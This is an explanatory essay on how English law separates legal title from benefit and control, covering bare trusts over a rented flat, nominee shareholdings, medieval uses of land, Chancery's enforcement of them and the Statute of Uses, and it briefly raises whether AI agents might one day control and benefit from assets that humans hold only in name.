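# Legal title without benefit or control: uses, trusts, nominees and AI systems

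## How legal title can be separated from benefit and control

Legal title is ownership according to the law's formal records and rules, such as a deed or a company's register of shareholders. In English law and the many legal systems that grew out of it, the person with legal title need not be the one who benefits from the property or decides what happens to it. For example, an aunt can hold title to a house for her nephew, and a bank can hold title to shares for a customer whose name the company never learns.

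HM Land Registry, which registers land in England and Wales, compares property ownership to a glass jar of sweets in its public guide *Legal estates and beneficial interests* (2026). The jar is the legal title, and HM Land Registry records only who owns that. Several people can own the jar together, but none of them can own a piece of it. The sweets are the beneficial interest, which is the enforceable right to the income and value of property, whoever holds legal title. People can divide the sweets in any proportion, such as 75% and 25%, and they may be entirely different people from the owners of the jar.

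Control is the power to decide what happens to the property, whether someone has that power by legal right or only in fact. It is distinct from both legal title and benefit.

The split between legal title and benefit goes back to medieval landowners who conveyed land to people they trusted. As the Ames Foundation's *English Legal History* outlines, the common-law courts came to ignore the person who took the benefit, while the Lord Chancellor's court protected that person. In the modern descendant of this arrangement, the trust, a trustee holds the title for a beneficiary. HMRC's *TSEM9010*, a page from the UK tax authority's manual on trusts, gives the general rule that if the legal owner and the beneficial owner are different people, the legal owner holds the property on trust for the beneficial owner.

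A nominee is a person or company that is named as the owner of property but acts on another's instructions. A nominee is normally a bare trustee, which means it has no active management duties and must deal with the property as an absolutely entitled beneficiary directs. Trustees, beneficiaries and nominees can be humans or companies, because both are legal persons, meaning the law allows them to hold rights, own property and sue.

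### Ownership as a bundle

Lawyers often describe ownership as a bundle whose parts different people can hold. The Oxford lawyer Tony Honoré wrote the best-known list of these parts in 1961. As summarized by the Ames Foundation, it includes the rights to possess a thing, use it, manage it (decide who else may use it and how), take the income from it, and consume or destroy its capital.

The bundle contains burdens as well as rights. *‘Standard Jural Relations of Ownership’*, which combines Honoré's list with the work of the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, describes a group of rights, privileges, powers and immunities, each matched by a position that someone else holds. For example, a right is matched by another person's duty, and a power to change the legal situation by another person's exposure to the change. Because much of what a trustee has is duty, "positions" is a better word than "rights"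 for what a trustee and a beneficiary hold between them.

Philosophers disagree about how far to take this. On the strong version of the theory, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, property is whatever set of entitlements the law grants, with no prior idea of ownership behind it. Others hold that full ownership has a definite content of its own, especially for land and movable goods. Both views are compatible with a trust giving title to one person and benefit to another.

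Dividing ownership can also eliminate some of the owner's powers. Grey's *The Disintegration of Property* gives the example of an owner who can leave land idle on a whim. Once the owner conveys the land to a trustee for a beneficiary, nobody has that power. Grey's point applies to a trustee who must manage the land productively, but it applies less well to a bare trust, where a sole adult beneficiary can tell the trustee to leave the land idle.

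### A flat in someone else's name

Suppose a flat in England is worth £300,000 and a tenant rents it for £1,200 a month. The land register names B as the sole owner. B holds the flat as a bare trustee for C, an adult who supplied all the purchase money, and the two of them have signed a short declaration saying so. (The writing matters. An express trust of land requires it, although a trust may also arise by operation of law where one person buys with another's funds.)

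B can sell because the *Land Registration Act 2002* lets the registered proprietor exercise an owner's powers. A buyer may treat those powers as free of any limit that does not appear on the register or come from the Act itself. B owes C a duty not to sell without C's agreement, but a sale in breach of that duty can still give the buyer a good title. The Act protects only the buyer's title and does not affect whether the sale was lawful, so C may still have a claim against B.

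A warning on the register can reduce the danger. According to HM Land Registry's *Practice guide 24* (2025), a sole owner who is a trustee must apply for a "Form A restriction", which usually prevents a sale by one trustee acting alone from being registered. B would then need a second trustee. Once the buyer has paid the £300,000 to both trustees, C's interest moves from the flat to the money, which lawyers call overreaching. But HM Land Registry does not enter the restriction automatically for a sole owner. If B does not apply, C can, but unless B has consented, HM Land Registry must notify B, who has 15 working days to object.

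B receives the rent first, as the landlord named in the tenancy agreement, but it belongs to C and B must pass it on. *Who Really Pays the Tax* (McLaughlin, 2025) explains that income tax on rent and capital gains tax on a sale both follow beneficial ownership, so C must declare the rental income of £14,400 a year. C should keep the signed declaration safe, because under *CG70230* HMRC treats the legal owner as the beneficial owner unless there is evidence to the contrary. HMRC's list of signs of beneficial ownership also includes occupying the land, receiving the rent, having paid for the property and receiving the proceeds when it is sold.

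If the tenant stops paying, B can sue the tenant. C ordinarily cannot, because C has no contract with the tenant. C can instead sue B for rent that B has kept, for loss from an improper sale, or to have the title transferred into C's name.

Liability for council tax depends less on who gains from a property. The *Local Government Finance Act 1992* ranks the people who may be liable, with residents first and the "owner" last, so a tenant pays while living in the flat. Since 1 May 2026, a tenant who gives notice and moves out early remains liable until the notice period ends, according to North Northamptonshire Council's *Paying council tax when a tenant leaves*. After that, the owner pays if the flat is empty. For this tax, the owner is the person who holds the freehold or a lease of at least six months, with no other lease of at least six months beneath it.

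The owner is probably B rather than C. In *Council Tax* (2025), the barrister Simon Hill discusses two tribunal decisions which suggest that a beneficial interest alone does not make someone the owner. In one of them, from 2018, a son stood to inherit his late father's home. The tribunal thought he might have a beneficial interest at best, and certainly did not have the freehold. Both decisions point towards the person named on the title, but they are weak authority for a flat like C's, because Hill finds the reasoning hard to follow and both involved the estates of people who had died.

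B is also exposed under the *Housing Act 2004*, which gives councils powers over housing conditions and the licensing of some rented homes. The Act defines the "person having control" of premises as whoever receives the full rent (strictly, at least two-thirds of the annual value), whether for themselves or as an agent or trustee. B meets this definition by collecting the £1,200 as C's trustee, even though B keeps none of the money.

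### Five questions for any divided ownership

Each of these disputes depends on a different fact about B and C. Together they raise five questions that apply equally to a medieval manor, a block of shares or a company run by software.

| Question | Answer for the flat |
|---|---|
| Whose name is on the record? | B's |
| Who gives binding instructions? | C, although a buyer can rely on B's signature |
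| Who takes the income and the capital? | C: £1,200 a month, and £300,000 on a sale |
| Who can enforce the arrangement or replace the title holder? | C, by suing B or calling for the title |
| Who answers for the debts? | For council tax, the tenant and then probably B; under the housing law, B; for income tax, C |

The answer to the fourth question determines whether C has a right or is merely receiving a favour. If no court would hear C's claim, B could keep the rent, and C would depend entirely on B's goodwill. The fifth question rarely has a single answer. A trustee can usually recover proper expenses from the trust property, so C may ultimately bear the cost of an unpaid bill, but the creditor will still pursue B first.

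### Benefit without control, and control without benefit

In the flat example C has both the benefit and the right to give orders, but different people can hold them. Suppose C hires a manager who chooses the tenants, sets the rent and arranges the repairs for a fee of £120 a month. The manager makes nearly every decision about the flat. Yet if its value rises to £330,000, the manager gets none of the extra £30,000, because the fee is only pay for work. The manager has control without benefit, and keeps that control only until C ends the contract.

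A passive investor is in the opposite position, taking the income and leaving the decisions to someone else. Trusts that hold company shares show how the law treats this split. In an example from HMRC's *VGROUPS02250*, a nominee holds 100 shares for another person. The company pays dividends to the nominee and accepts only the nominee's vote, but the nominee must pass on the money and vote as the other person wishes, so HMRC regards that person as in control. In HMRC's view, however, trustees who are not bare trustees can be said to control a company themselves if they hold 52% of its votes for a trust, even though the dividends are for the beneficiaries.

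Even then, the trustees' duty to their beneficiaries limits their control. In an HMRC example, two trustees hold 26% of the votes for one trust, 26% for a second and 26% of their own. They cannot add these together to claim control with 78%, because they must cast each trust's votes in the interests of that trust's beneficiaries, and the two groups may want different things.

A London dispute shows how an owner can hold legal title to a house while a company controls it and takes much of the rent. Noshaba Khiljee agreed that We Invest would manage her house, keep the rents and pay her £3,400 a month. The agreement barred the company from letting it as a house in multiple occupation, meaning one shared by separate households. We Invest did so anyway and, as Local Government Lawyer reported, collected between £7,000 and £10,000 a month. When the letting continued after the licence for this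 use expired, the council penalised both of them, and Khiljee's penalty was £24,500.

Her appeal depended on whether she received at least two-thirds of the full rent, which would make her a "person having control". The council compared the £3,400 she received with the roughly £5,000 the house would have fetched as a lawful family home, which put her just above two-thirds. The first tribunal agreed, according to Landmark Chambers' *Upper Tribunal clarifies meaning of rack rent in important HMO decision*. The Upper Tribunal instead based the full rent on how the company was actually using the house, according to Property Industry Eye's *HMO landlord wins appeal against penalty*. Two-thirds of even £7,000 is about £4,670, so Khiljee received too little to meet the test, and the tribunal set aside her penalty. She had kept the title and a fixed income, while the manager made the decisions and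 kept everything above £3,400.

A holder has bare title only if they have neither benefit nor control. Khiljee had more than that, since she still had her monthly payment and an agreement she could enforce. B comes close to bare title, with no right to the rent or to overrule C. But even bare title carries some power, because B can still transfer the flat to a stranger by signing.

### Two meanings of "beneficial owner"

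The phrase "beneficial owner" causes confusion because lawyers use it for two different people. In trust law it means the person with the right to the property's value. C, not B, is therefore the beneficial owner of the flat, and this would still be true if C were a company or a charity.

Disclosure law, which exists largely to stop criminals hiding money behind companies and trusts, uses a wider idea of beneficial ownership. A company's beneficial owner is the natural person (a human being) who ultimately owns or controls it. The Central Bank of Bahrain's rulebook entry *Beneficial owner* follows the wording of the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Under that entry, only natural persons can be beneficial owners, and a company or trust can have several at once. For a trust, they include the person who set it up, the trustees,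 any protector (someone with powers to oversee the trustees), the beneficiaries, and any other natural person with ultimate effective control.

A bank that applied this wording to the flat would record B as well as C, even though B has no beneficial interest. If C were a company, the bank would have to look for the human behind it. Nominee directors, who run a company on someone else's instructions, are treated in the opposite way to trustees. *Nominee Arrangements* (2024), from CFATF, the task force's Caribbean counterpart, states that such a director is never the beneficial owner. To avoid confusion, it is safer to call C's right to the value a "beneficial interest" and to keep "beneficial owner" for the human who must be identified under disclosure law.

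Both bodies of law assume that a human or another legal person ultimately controls or benefits from the asset. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that acts towards a goal without step-by-step human direction, might one day take that person's place. Could humans come to hold only the title to assets that AI systems both control and benefit from, and what law or fact would cause or prevent this?

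## The medieval use of land

From the 1320s, English landowners began giving away the legal title to their land while continuing to live there and take the income. Lawyers called this arrangement a use. According to *Trust and Fiduciary Duty in the Early Common Law* (Seipp, 2011), it spread for several decades, probably without any court regularly enforcing it. In 1502 a judge named Frowyk remarked in court that most of the land in England had been put into uses. This was not a survey finding, but other lawyers of the time also thought the practice was very common.

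### How a landowner made a use

Suppose a knight called Robert wants to put his manor into a use. He meets three friends on the land and hands over possession to them in a ceremony called livery of seisin. The grant is a feoffment, which makes the friends feoffees. In the model wording in the Ames Foundation's *Uses and the Statute of Uses*, the owner conveys the land to the three feoffees and the survivor of them, "to the use of" himself. Robert is now the beneficiary, or *cestui que use* in the lawyers' French of the period.

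The friends own the manor as joint tenants. When one dies, the other two own all of it and his heir inherits none of it. Seipp found that landowners nearly always chose at least three feoffees, which made it unlikely that the title would descend from a last survivor to his heir. If the group dwindled, the survivors could convey the manor to a new group. Gregory Adgore, who lectured on uses in about 1490, taught that the new feoffees would also hold for the original owner unless the conveyance expressly stated otherwise.

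A neighbour would notice no change, because Robert still lives in the house and collects the rents. He may even keep the title deeds, as Hannay points out in *Damna Usuum* (2025). The feoffees usually manage nothing. If Robert wants to sell, he tells them to convey the manor to the buyer.

Before he dies, Robert declares his will. He might instruct the feoffees to give one field to a younger son, to raise a daughter's marriage portion from the rents, and to convey the rest of the land to his eldest son at 21. The feoffees then carry out these instructions as the owners of the land.

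By the late fifteenth century, uses were so common that Chancery, the Lord Chancellor's court, presumed one whenever an owner conveyed land and received nothing in return. Conversely, it treated a seller who had been paid for land but had not yet conveyed it as holding it to the buyer's use.

### What the use avoided

Outside London and some boroughs with their own customs, the common law did not let anyone leave freehold land by will. The land went to the eldest male heir. A use avoided this rule because Robert no longer owned the manor when he died, so his heir could not inherit it. The feoffees already held the title and followed Robert's instructions.

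For the same reason, Robert's feudal lord lost valuable payments, known as feudal incidents, that fell due when land passed by inheritance. An adult heir paid a sum called relief. If the heir to land held by knight service was under 21, the lord took both the child and the land into wardship. He kept the profits until the heir came of age and paid only for the child's reasonable upkeep. He could also sell the right to arrange the heir's marriage. By this time the regular rents and services were hardly worth collecting, so lords profited mainly from the incidents. The king gained most from them because he was always a lord and never a tenant.

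A use also gave some protection against forfeiture. A traitor's land went to the Crown and a felon's to his lord, but a beneficiary had no legal title to lose. A law report of about 1465 covers the case of a convicted felon whose land was held by feoffees. The reporter was sure that the lord could not claim the land in Chancery, but did not know who could.

A lord permanently lost the incidents of land given to a monastery, because a monastery never died, married or left an underage heir. The Statute of Mortmain of 1279 therefore required an expensive royal licence for such gifts. Landowners avoided this requirement by conveying the land to feoffees, who held it for the monastery and passed on the income.

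### A manor worth £40 a year

Suppose Robert's manor produces £40 a year and he dies when his heir is 11, so that the wardship would last ten years. The child's upkeep would cost £8 a year, and the right to arrange the heir's marriage would sell for £60.

| | Robert dies holding the title | Robert's feoffees hold the title |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years' income (£400) | The lord takes it | The feoffees spend it as Robert's will directs |
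| The heir's upkeep (£80) | The lord pays | The feoffees pay from the income |
| The heir's marriage (£60) | The lord sells it | The family arranges it |
| The lord's net gain | £380 | Nothing beyond the usual rents and services |

The lord therefore loses £380, which is nine and a half years' income from the manor. If the heir had been 25, there would have been no wardship, and the use would have saved only the relief.

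The sums could be much larger for a great family. When Lord Dacre of the South died in 1533, feoffees held most of his lands and his heir was 18. The lands meant for the heir were worth slightly over £700 a year, according to the Ames Foundation, so a wardship lasting until he was 21 would have taken about £2,100 from those lands alone, before upkeep. The heir would not have gained all of this money by avoiding wardship, because Dacre's will required the feoffees to keep the land until he was 24 and to spend some of the income on debts and a niece's marriage.

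A use could both avoid these payments and provide for a landowner's family, so it is hard to tell which motive lay behind it. Christopher St German, a lawyer who wrote about uses around 1530, gave wills and marriage settlements as the two main reasons for them, while the king's lawyers stressed fraud. Providing for daughters and younger sons would have been a good reason to make a use even if lords had lost no money as a result.

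### Why landowners relied on a promise

Robert could have made his instructions a legal condition of the grant. But the Statute of Marlborough of 1267 had already invalidated conveyances whose purpose was to deprive lords of wardships, and a condition in favour of the heir helped a lord to prove that purpose.

In a case of 1371, translated in the Ames Foundation's *The Age of Equity*, a knight named T. de St Edmunds claimed the wardship of a dead tenant's son. The defendant produced a deed by which the tenant had granted the manor outright to him and others. St Edmunds replied that the grantees had agreed to convey it to the boy when he came of age. The court was willing to let St Edmunds prove this despite the deed, because if it was true the boy would have a right to enter the land as an adult.

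Another drawback of conditions was that only the grantor or his heir could enforce them. If a landowner used a condition to leave land to a younger son, the only person who could enforce it after the landowner's death was the heir, who would otherwise have inherited the land. An informal promise avoided both problems, but the beneficiary had no remedy in the common-law courts.

### Where the idea came from

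Historians have traced the use to Franciscan friars and to Roman, Germanic and Islamic law. The Franciscan origin is the best documented. The friars reached England in 1224 under a rule that forbade them to own anything. According to a chronicle that Thomas of Eccleston finished in about 1258 or 1259, Richard the Miller gave a house in Oxford to the townspeople to hold for the friars. The legal historian F. W. Maitland concluded that the friars were the first to employ the use on a large scale.

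Zartaloudis (2012), in *Theories of origin as to the progenitor of the trust*, points out that people were already holding land *ad opus* (on behalf of) others before the friars arrived, so the friars did not necessarily invent the use. Domesday Book, the survey of 1086, contains similar wording, although Seipp thinks it describes temporary arrangements, such as looking after the land of someone away on pilgrimage. The friars' needs also differed from Robert's, because they wanted somewhere to live without having any right to it. An enforceable use would have conflicted with their vow of poverty.

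Until the nineteenth century, scholars generally traced the use to Roman law, according to Rounds in a trustee's handbook of 2012. A Roman could use a *fideicommissum* to ask his heir to pass property to someone else. English clergy knew Roman law, so they could have borrowed the idea. A 1911 encyclopedia entry reprinted in *History of the Trust* favours the Roman theory, but acknowledges that a *fideicommissum* could be made only by will and that Roman law had no permanent relationship like the one between a trustee and a beneficiary.

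The Germanic *salman* was a third party who agreed to carry out an owner's wishes during the owner's life or after death, much as a feoffee did. *The Origins of the Modern English Trust Revisited* describes a version of the theory in which the Normans brought the *salman* to England in the eleventh century. If so, the family use took about 250 years to develop from it.

The Islamic *waqf* is a permanent endowment run by a trustee. Its income goes to charity, either immediately or after the founder's family has died out. In one account, Franciscans returning from the Crusades brought the idea to England. Gaudiosi's *The Influence of the Islamic Law of Waqf* (1988) compares typical *waqf* documents with the 1264 statutes of Merton College, Oxford, and finds many similarities. The comparison is more persuasive for a charitable college than for a family manor. A *waqf* was irrevocable, its property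 could not normally be sold, and nobody owned the property after the founder gave it up. Robert, by contrast, could change his will or have the manor sold, and his feoffees owned it outright.

All three foreign theories rely mainly on resemblance, which is weak evidence because legal systems with similar restrictions may produce similar ways around them. Seipp regards the use as an English invention. Zartaloudis doubts that it had any single origin and warns that historians have often made confident claims from sparse records. A local explanation has the most support, since it accounts for the timing. Until 1290 a lord could block a conveyance by his tenant that harmed the lord's interests. The statute *Quia Emptores* removed this veto that year, and the family use appeared about a generation later.

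### How the promise became enforceable

At first the beneficiary could rely only on the feoffees' honour, and an AI system that was promised something today would probably be in the same position. Church courts were the first to enforce the feoffees' obligations. Records from two of them in Kent show judges doing so as early as 1375, and often in the first half of the fifteenth century. *The ecclesiastical contributions to the development and enforcement of the English feoffment* (Devine, 1984) also concluded that the Church's courts probably acted before the Chancellor. These courts already supervised wills, which often contained instructions to feoffees.

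In 1402 the House of Commons asked for a remedy against "disloyal" feoffees who sold land or borrowed against it instead of carrying out the owner's wishes. Parliament passed no statute, but the Chancellor eventually provided a remedy. He was usually a bishop, and he already heard petitions from people the common law could not help. By 1420 at the latest he was hearing complaints against feoffees.

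Thomas Messynden the younger sent one of these petitions in about 1420 to Thomas Langley, Bishop of Durham and Chancellor. Messynden's father had conveyed land at Healing in Lincolnshire, worth £10 a year, to John Barneby, John See and the parsons of two nearby churches, Richard Pierson and John West. The four men were to convey the land to the son when he reached 18. He was now over 18 and had asked them many times, but they refused and said they would keep the land for themselves.

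Messynden asked the Chancellor to summon the four men, on pain of a penalty, to explain themselves in Chancery. He asked for this "for God and as a work of charity" because he could recover nothing at common law. (He called his father's instruction a condition, which the common law might have enforced for an heir, but he did not explain why that route was closed to him.)

A common-law court would have looked to the legal title, which the four feoffees held. The Chancellor could make them answer on oath about what they had promised and order them to convey the land to Messynden, giving him the legal title he lacked. In a Chancery case of 1494 that Seipp lists, a defendant faced a penalty of £100 for failing to return an estate. In another, from 1467, the claimant's lawyer asked the Chancellor to imprison a feoffee until he made good the loss of the land.

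A case from 1464 shows how the common law courts differed from Chancery. A feoffee sued his own beneficiary for trespass after the beneficiary went onto the land, cut down trees and spoiled the grass. The beneficiary's lawyer, Catesby, argued that the feoffee held the land only for the beneficiary's use. Moyle, the judge, agreed that this would be a good defence in Chancery, but said that in his court "the feoffee shall have the land". For the damage to the grass, Catesby then claimed that the feoffee had granted his client an ordinary lease, which the common law would recognise even though it would not recognise the use.

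### What the feoffees could still do

The feoffees had the full legal title, so they could sell the land, grant it to others and sue over it. They could betray the beneficiary by refusing to convey the land, as Messynden alleged, or by selling it and keeping the money. Several joint feoffees were safer than one because a dishonest feoffee would have to deal with the others, but this did not protect the beneficiary if they all acted together.

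In 1453 the view in Chancery was that if a feoffee had passed the land to someone else, the original owner could sue that feoffee for its value. He could also pursue a second feoffee who had taken the land on trust, but not one who had taken it in good faith. By about 1465 even a buyer who had paid for the land was bound by the use if he had been told about it. The rule that developed protected only a buyer who paid value and did not know of the use.

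Chief Justice Hussey recalled in 1482 that, less than thirty years earlier, the judges had agreed that a beneficiary also could not enforce a use against a dead feoffee's heir. Chancery had abandoned that limit by about 1483. The beneficiary's claim had begun as a claim against the people who made the promise, but it became much more like property once it could be enforced against almost anyone who held the land except an innocent buyer.

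Honest feoffees could also be held liable. In the 1467 case, a feoffee held land for a woman who then married. She and her husband sold it, she received the money, and the feoffee conveyed the land to the buyer at the couple's request. After her husband died, she sued the feoffee and won. The Chancellor held that a married woman could not truly consent to such a sale, so the instructions the feoffee had followed were invalid.

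Chancery's power also depended on whether it could give the feoffee orders. Richard III had often been chosen as a feoffee before he became king, but according to the 1911 encyclopedia entry, a king held land free of any use. Parliament therefore had to pass a special Act to transfer his title to his fellow feoffees or, where he had none, to the beneficiaries.

### Parliament treats the beneficiary as an owner

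In the 1502 case Frowyk remarked that the common law treated a landowner who had made a feoffment as a complete outsider to the land. This was an exaggeration, even as a description of the common-law courts. A beneficiary's interest could count towards the property qualification for jury service, and the beneficiary could support his feoffee's lawsuit without breaking the rules against meddling in other people's litigation.

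Beginning in 1376, Parliament passed a series of statutes to deal with problems that arose when one person held title to land and another took the profits.

| Year | What the statute did |
|---|---|
| 1376 | Acted against debtors who conveyed land away and kept its profits |
| 1377 and 1402 | Let people who had lost land sue whoever was taking the profits |
| 1391 | Applied the mortmain rules to land held for the Church or for guilds |
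| 1484 | Let a beneficiary convey the land without the feoffees |
| 1485 | Let claimants to entailed land, which had to stay in a family line, sue the beneficiary |
| 1490 | Gave lords their feudal incidents if the beneficiary died without a will |
| 1504 | Let creditors take a beneficiary's land to satisfy debts |

The 1391 Act stopped monasteries from avoiding the Statute of Mortmain by having others hold land for them. Anyone holding land for a religious body had to obtain a licence or dispose of the land by the following Michaelmas (29 September). Otherwise the land would be forfeit, as if the monastery had bought it directly.

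The 1484 Act was meant to protect buyers. A beneficiary living on a manor might sell it, take the money and only then reveal that feoffees owned it. Parliament therefore made his conveyance effective against himself, his heirs and anyone who held the land only for his use. The feoffees kept their title, so they and the beneficiary could now each convey the same land, and a buyer had to worry about secret dealings by either.

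Soon afterwards lawyers began to call the beneficiary the "owner", though his ownership was still incomplete. As Hannay explains, he could sell or lease the land himself but could not authorise a friend or attorney to sell it for him. He also lacked the legal possession he needed to sue a trespasser, and he could not seize a tenant's goods for unpaid rent without the feoffees.

The 1490 Act (often dated 1489 because of how Parliament counted its sessions) applied when a beneficiary died after Easter 1490 without declaring a will. If his heir was under age, the lord could claim wardship of the heir and the land as if there had been no use. An adult heir had to pay relief. Robert's lord would recover the £380 if Robert died without a will, but would still get nothing if Robert had made one. Landowners who made wills therefore kept their main advantage, and the Crown's attempts to remove it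 led to the Statute of Uses in 1536.

Uses drew other complaints besides those about revenue. Thomas Audley, a lawyer who later became Lord Chancellor, argued in a 1526 lecture that they made every title uncertain. At common law, land changed hands by a ceremony on the land, a written document or a court record. With a use, it could pass by spoken words that witnesses later repeated in Chancery, where he thought the result depended largely on the judge's whim. Audley had a point about secrecy, because buyers had no general public register of titles to check.

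### The five questions

The answers for Robert's manor would have changed considerably between the first decades of the use and the early sixteenth century.

| Question | In the 1330s | By 1504 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose name is on the record? | The feoffees', in any deed, though there is no public register | The same |
| Who gives binding instructions? | Robert gives them, but only honour binds the feoffees | Robert, and after his death his will, with Chancery to enforce both |
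| Who takes the income and the capital? | Robert and the people he names, if the feoffees keep their word | The same people, with a right that Chancery protects |
| Who can enforce the arrangement or replace the title holder? | Probably nobody, in any regular way | The beneficiary, through Chancery, except against an innocent buyer; he can also convey the land himself |
| Who answers for the debts? | The feoffees owe the lord his rents and services; Robert's own creditors may be unable to reach the land | The feoffees still owe the rents and services, but Robert's creditors can now take the land |

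## The Statute of Uses and the rise of the modern trust

The Statute of Uses (1536) transferred the legal title to land from feoffees to the beneficiary. Henry VIII wanted it chiefly for the money. He needed cash for his wars in France, repeated taxes had already caused unrest, and landowners who made wills could still deprive him of wardships despite the 1490 Act. The Statute ended the simplest kind of use, but lawyers and the Court of Chancery built the modern trust out of the uses it did not reach.

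### The failed bargain with Parliament

The Crown probably put its first bill to Parliament late in 1529. The bill would have invalidated every use that the parties did not enrol in the Court of Common Pleas. It would also have abolished entails for everyone except the nobility and required the deed for every sale of land to be read publicly in the parish. Parliament did not pass it.

Henry also negotiated with the House of Lords, where 30 of the 56 lay peers signed an agreement. It would let landowners leave two-thirds of their knight-service land by will, and the king would keep his wardship rights over the remaining third.

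Older histories date this agreement to 1529 and treat the exemption for noble entails as a concession to win the peers' support. Hannay's *The Origins of the Statute of Uses* (2025) argues that the bill and the agreement were unrelated. Five of the signatories became barons only in the first two days of December 1529, about a fortnight before the session ended. Another, the Earl of Derby, did not enter into his inheritance until January 1531. Hannay therefore thinks Henry reached the agreement in late 1530 or around January 1531.

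The Commons rejected these terms in March 1532. Edward Hall, a lawyer who sat in the Commons, recorded Henry's warning that he would "search out the extremity of the law". Hall thought his colleagues had blundered. He wrote that the king asked for half the land and would have settled for a third or a quarter, but the imperial ambassador reported at the time that Henry wanted a third. Hannay suggests that Hall, writing at least ten years later, confused the order of the offers.

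### Lord Dacre's lands

Thomas Fiennes, Lord Dacre of the South, was the first peer to die after the Commons' refusal with his land in the hands of feoffees. He died in September 1533, and the Crown made his will a test case. (Popular accounts sometimes confuse him with someone else. Tudor Times' *Landholding in Tudor England* calls him "Lord Darcy" and has him conveying his land to feoffees in 1535, when Dacre had been dead for over a year.)

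Juries in Kent and Sussex found that Dacre and his lawyers had made the will to cheat the king of the wardship of Dacre's heir. The feoffees lost possession of the land and challenged the Kent finding in Chancery. Their lawyers argued that a dying man does not plot fraud, and that Dacre had ordinary reasons for his will, such as paying his debts. One of them, Mountague, warned that so many inheritances now depended on uses that changing the law would cause great confusion. Pollard, arguing for the king, replied that uses did not exist in law, since a man could not give away his land and still have it.

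Thomas Audley, who had attacked uses in his 1526 lecture, was now Lord Chancellor. He and Thomas Cromwell, the king's secretary, met privately with the judges to decide whether a beneficiary could leave his use by will. According to the law report in the Ames Foundation's collection, five of them thought he could not and five thought he could, but Justice Port spoke so softly that Audley and Cromwell counted him on their side. Henry then ordered the judges to agree and promised his "best thanks" to those who held the will void. Three judges who had supported the will changed their position.

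The decision threatened past wills as well as future ones. Anyone whose title had ever passed through a will of a use might now lose the land. The Commons needed a statute to protect these titles, and the Crown could dictate its terms. The Act confirmed the wills of everyone who died before 1 May 1536.

Books date the Act to either 1535 or 1536. Its citation is 27 Hen. VIII, c. 10, and the twenty-seventh year of Henry's reign ran from April 1535 to April 1536. Plague delayed the session of Parliament until February 1536, which people at the time called February 1535 because the English year began on 25 March. Some modern writers, including Cannon in *Statute of Uses*, still use 1535.

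### How the Act executed a use

The Act applied when one person was "seised" of land "to the use, confidence or trust" of another person or a corporation. Being seised meant having the possession that went with a freehold. The law then treated the beneficiary as being "in lawful seisin, estate and possession" of the land. Lawyers said the Act "executed" the use, meaning it turned the use into legal title.

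Suppose a landowner conveyed a field "to A and his heirs, to the use of B and his heirs". Before the Act, A owned the field at common law, and B had to go to Chancery if A failed to honour the use. After the Act, legal title passed immediately through A to B without any further deed or ceremony, so A had nothing to sell or withhold.

B's legal interest is as large as B's use was. If the field goes to A to the use of B for life and then to the use of D, the Act gives B legal ownership for life and D the legal right to the field after B's death.

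The Act would have undone the arrangement for Robert's £40 manor. Robert would have become its legal owner and lost the power to leave it by will, so his lord would have gained the £380 from the wardship. (*The Statute of Uses and the Power to Devise* questions the common view that the Act abolished the power to leave land by will. But Parliament granted a new power four years later, which suggests that people at the time thought they had lost the old one.)

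The drafters realised late that the Act would also affect ordinary sales. Chancery already recognised a use in favour of a buyer who had paid, and the Act would turn that use into legal title, so a bargain could transfer a manor in secret. Later in the same session Parliament passed the Statute of Enrolments. A sale of this kind would transfer a freehold only if the parties put it in a sealed document and enrolled it within six months, at Westminster or in the county.

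Conveyancers found a way around enrolment as well. The seller sold the buyer a lease, which did not need enrolment, and then released the freehold to him. The courts had accepted this method by 1621.

### Uses the Act did not reach

The Act named both uses and trusts, which lawyers had long treated as the same thing, so landowners could not avoid it by writing "trust" instead of "use". *Uses and "Automatic" Resulting Trusts of Freehold* (Jones, 2013) lists three types of use that the Act did not execute: uses that gave the feoffees active duties, uses of property other than freehold land, and uses upon uses.

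Lord Dacre's will, for example, gave his feoffees the active duty of raising a marriage portion of 500 marks (£333) for his niece from the income of some of his lands. They needed the title to collect that income, so the Act would have left the title with them until they had raised the money. A father could also give land to trustees to manage and have them pay the income to his married daughter, so that her husband could not take it.

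A fine distinction determined who held the title. If A had to collect the rents and pay them to B, A kept the title, but if A only had to let B take the rents, the Act gave the title to B. *The Revival of Equitable Estates in the Seventeenth Century* (Yale, 1957) notes that some deeds combined the two instructions, which made them hard to interpret.

The Act did not cover leases because a leaseholder, even one with a term of 200 years, was not "seised". If a landowner transferred a lease to A to the use of B, A kept the legal title. The judges confirmed in 1580 that the Act did not execute such a use, and Chancery enforced the use. This was a large gap because a very long lease could carry most of the land's value.

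The *Duke of Norfolk's Case* of 1682 concerned a lease of this sort. In 1647 the Earl of Arundel arranged for trustees to hold a barony on a 200-year lease for his second son, Henry, and then for Henry's younger brother Charles if Henry inherited the earldom. Henry persuaded the trustee to transfer the lease to him in 1675. Two years later his elder brother died and Henry inherited the earldom. Charles sued, and the Lord Chancellor, Nottingham, ordered Henry to convey the barony to Charles for the rest of the 200 years and to account for the profits.

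The Act also did not cover money, plate and other movable property. People could have held these in trust even if no one had found a way around the Act for freehold land.

### The use upon a use

The remaining gap came from a court decision that at first seemed to strengthen the Act. Jane Tyrrel sold all her lands to her son for £400, according to Holdsworth's *A History of English Law* (1924), though Chest of Books' *Equitable Estates Since The Statute Of Uses* gives the price as £100. Because the son had paid, the sale implied a use in his favour, which the Act turned into legal title. But the deed also required him to hold the land to the use of Jane for her life, then of himself and the heirs of his body, and finally of Jane's heirs.

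In 1557 the Court of Wards held that these further uses were void because one use could not arise out of another, so Jane lost the land she had meant to keep for life. The judges of the Common Pleas agreed. A later judge, Anderson, explained that the payment already implied a use for the son, and that a different use in the same deed contradicted it.

This reasoning was open to objection. Yale imagines a deed stating that B bought the land as C's agent with C's money. A use for C would not contradict anything in that sale, but the courts do not seem to have considered such a case. Holdsworth points to a different justification that lawyers developed later. The Act applied only to someone seised of land or of a similar property right. A use was neither, so the Act could not execute a use that depended on another use.

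Under the rule, when a landowner granted land "to A to the use of B to the use of C", the Act moved the title from A to B and then had no further effect. In a common-law court, B owned the land outright and C had no claim, although the landowner plainly meant C to benefit.

### When Chancery began to protect C

C could get the land's benefit only by persuading the Chancellor that B could not in good conscience keep it. If Chancery agreed, B would hold the title for C much as a medieval feoffee had done, and the split between legal title and benefit that the Act was meant to remove would return. Historians disagree about when and why this happened.

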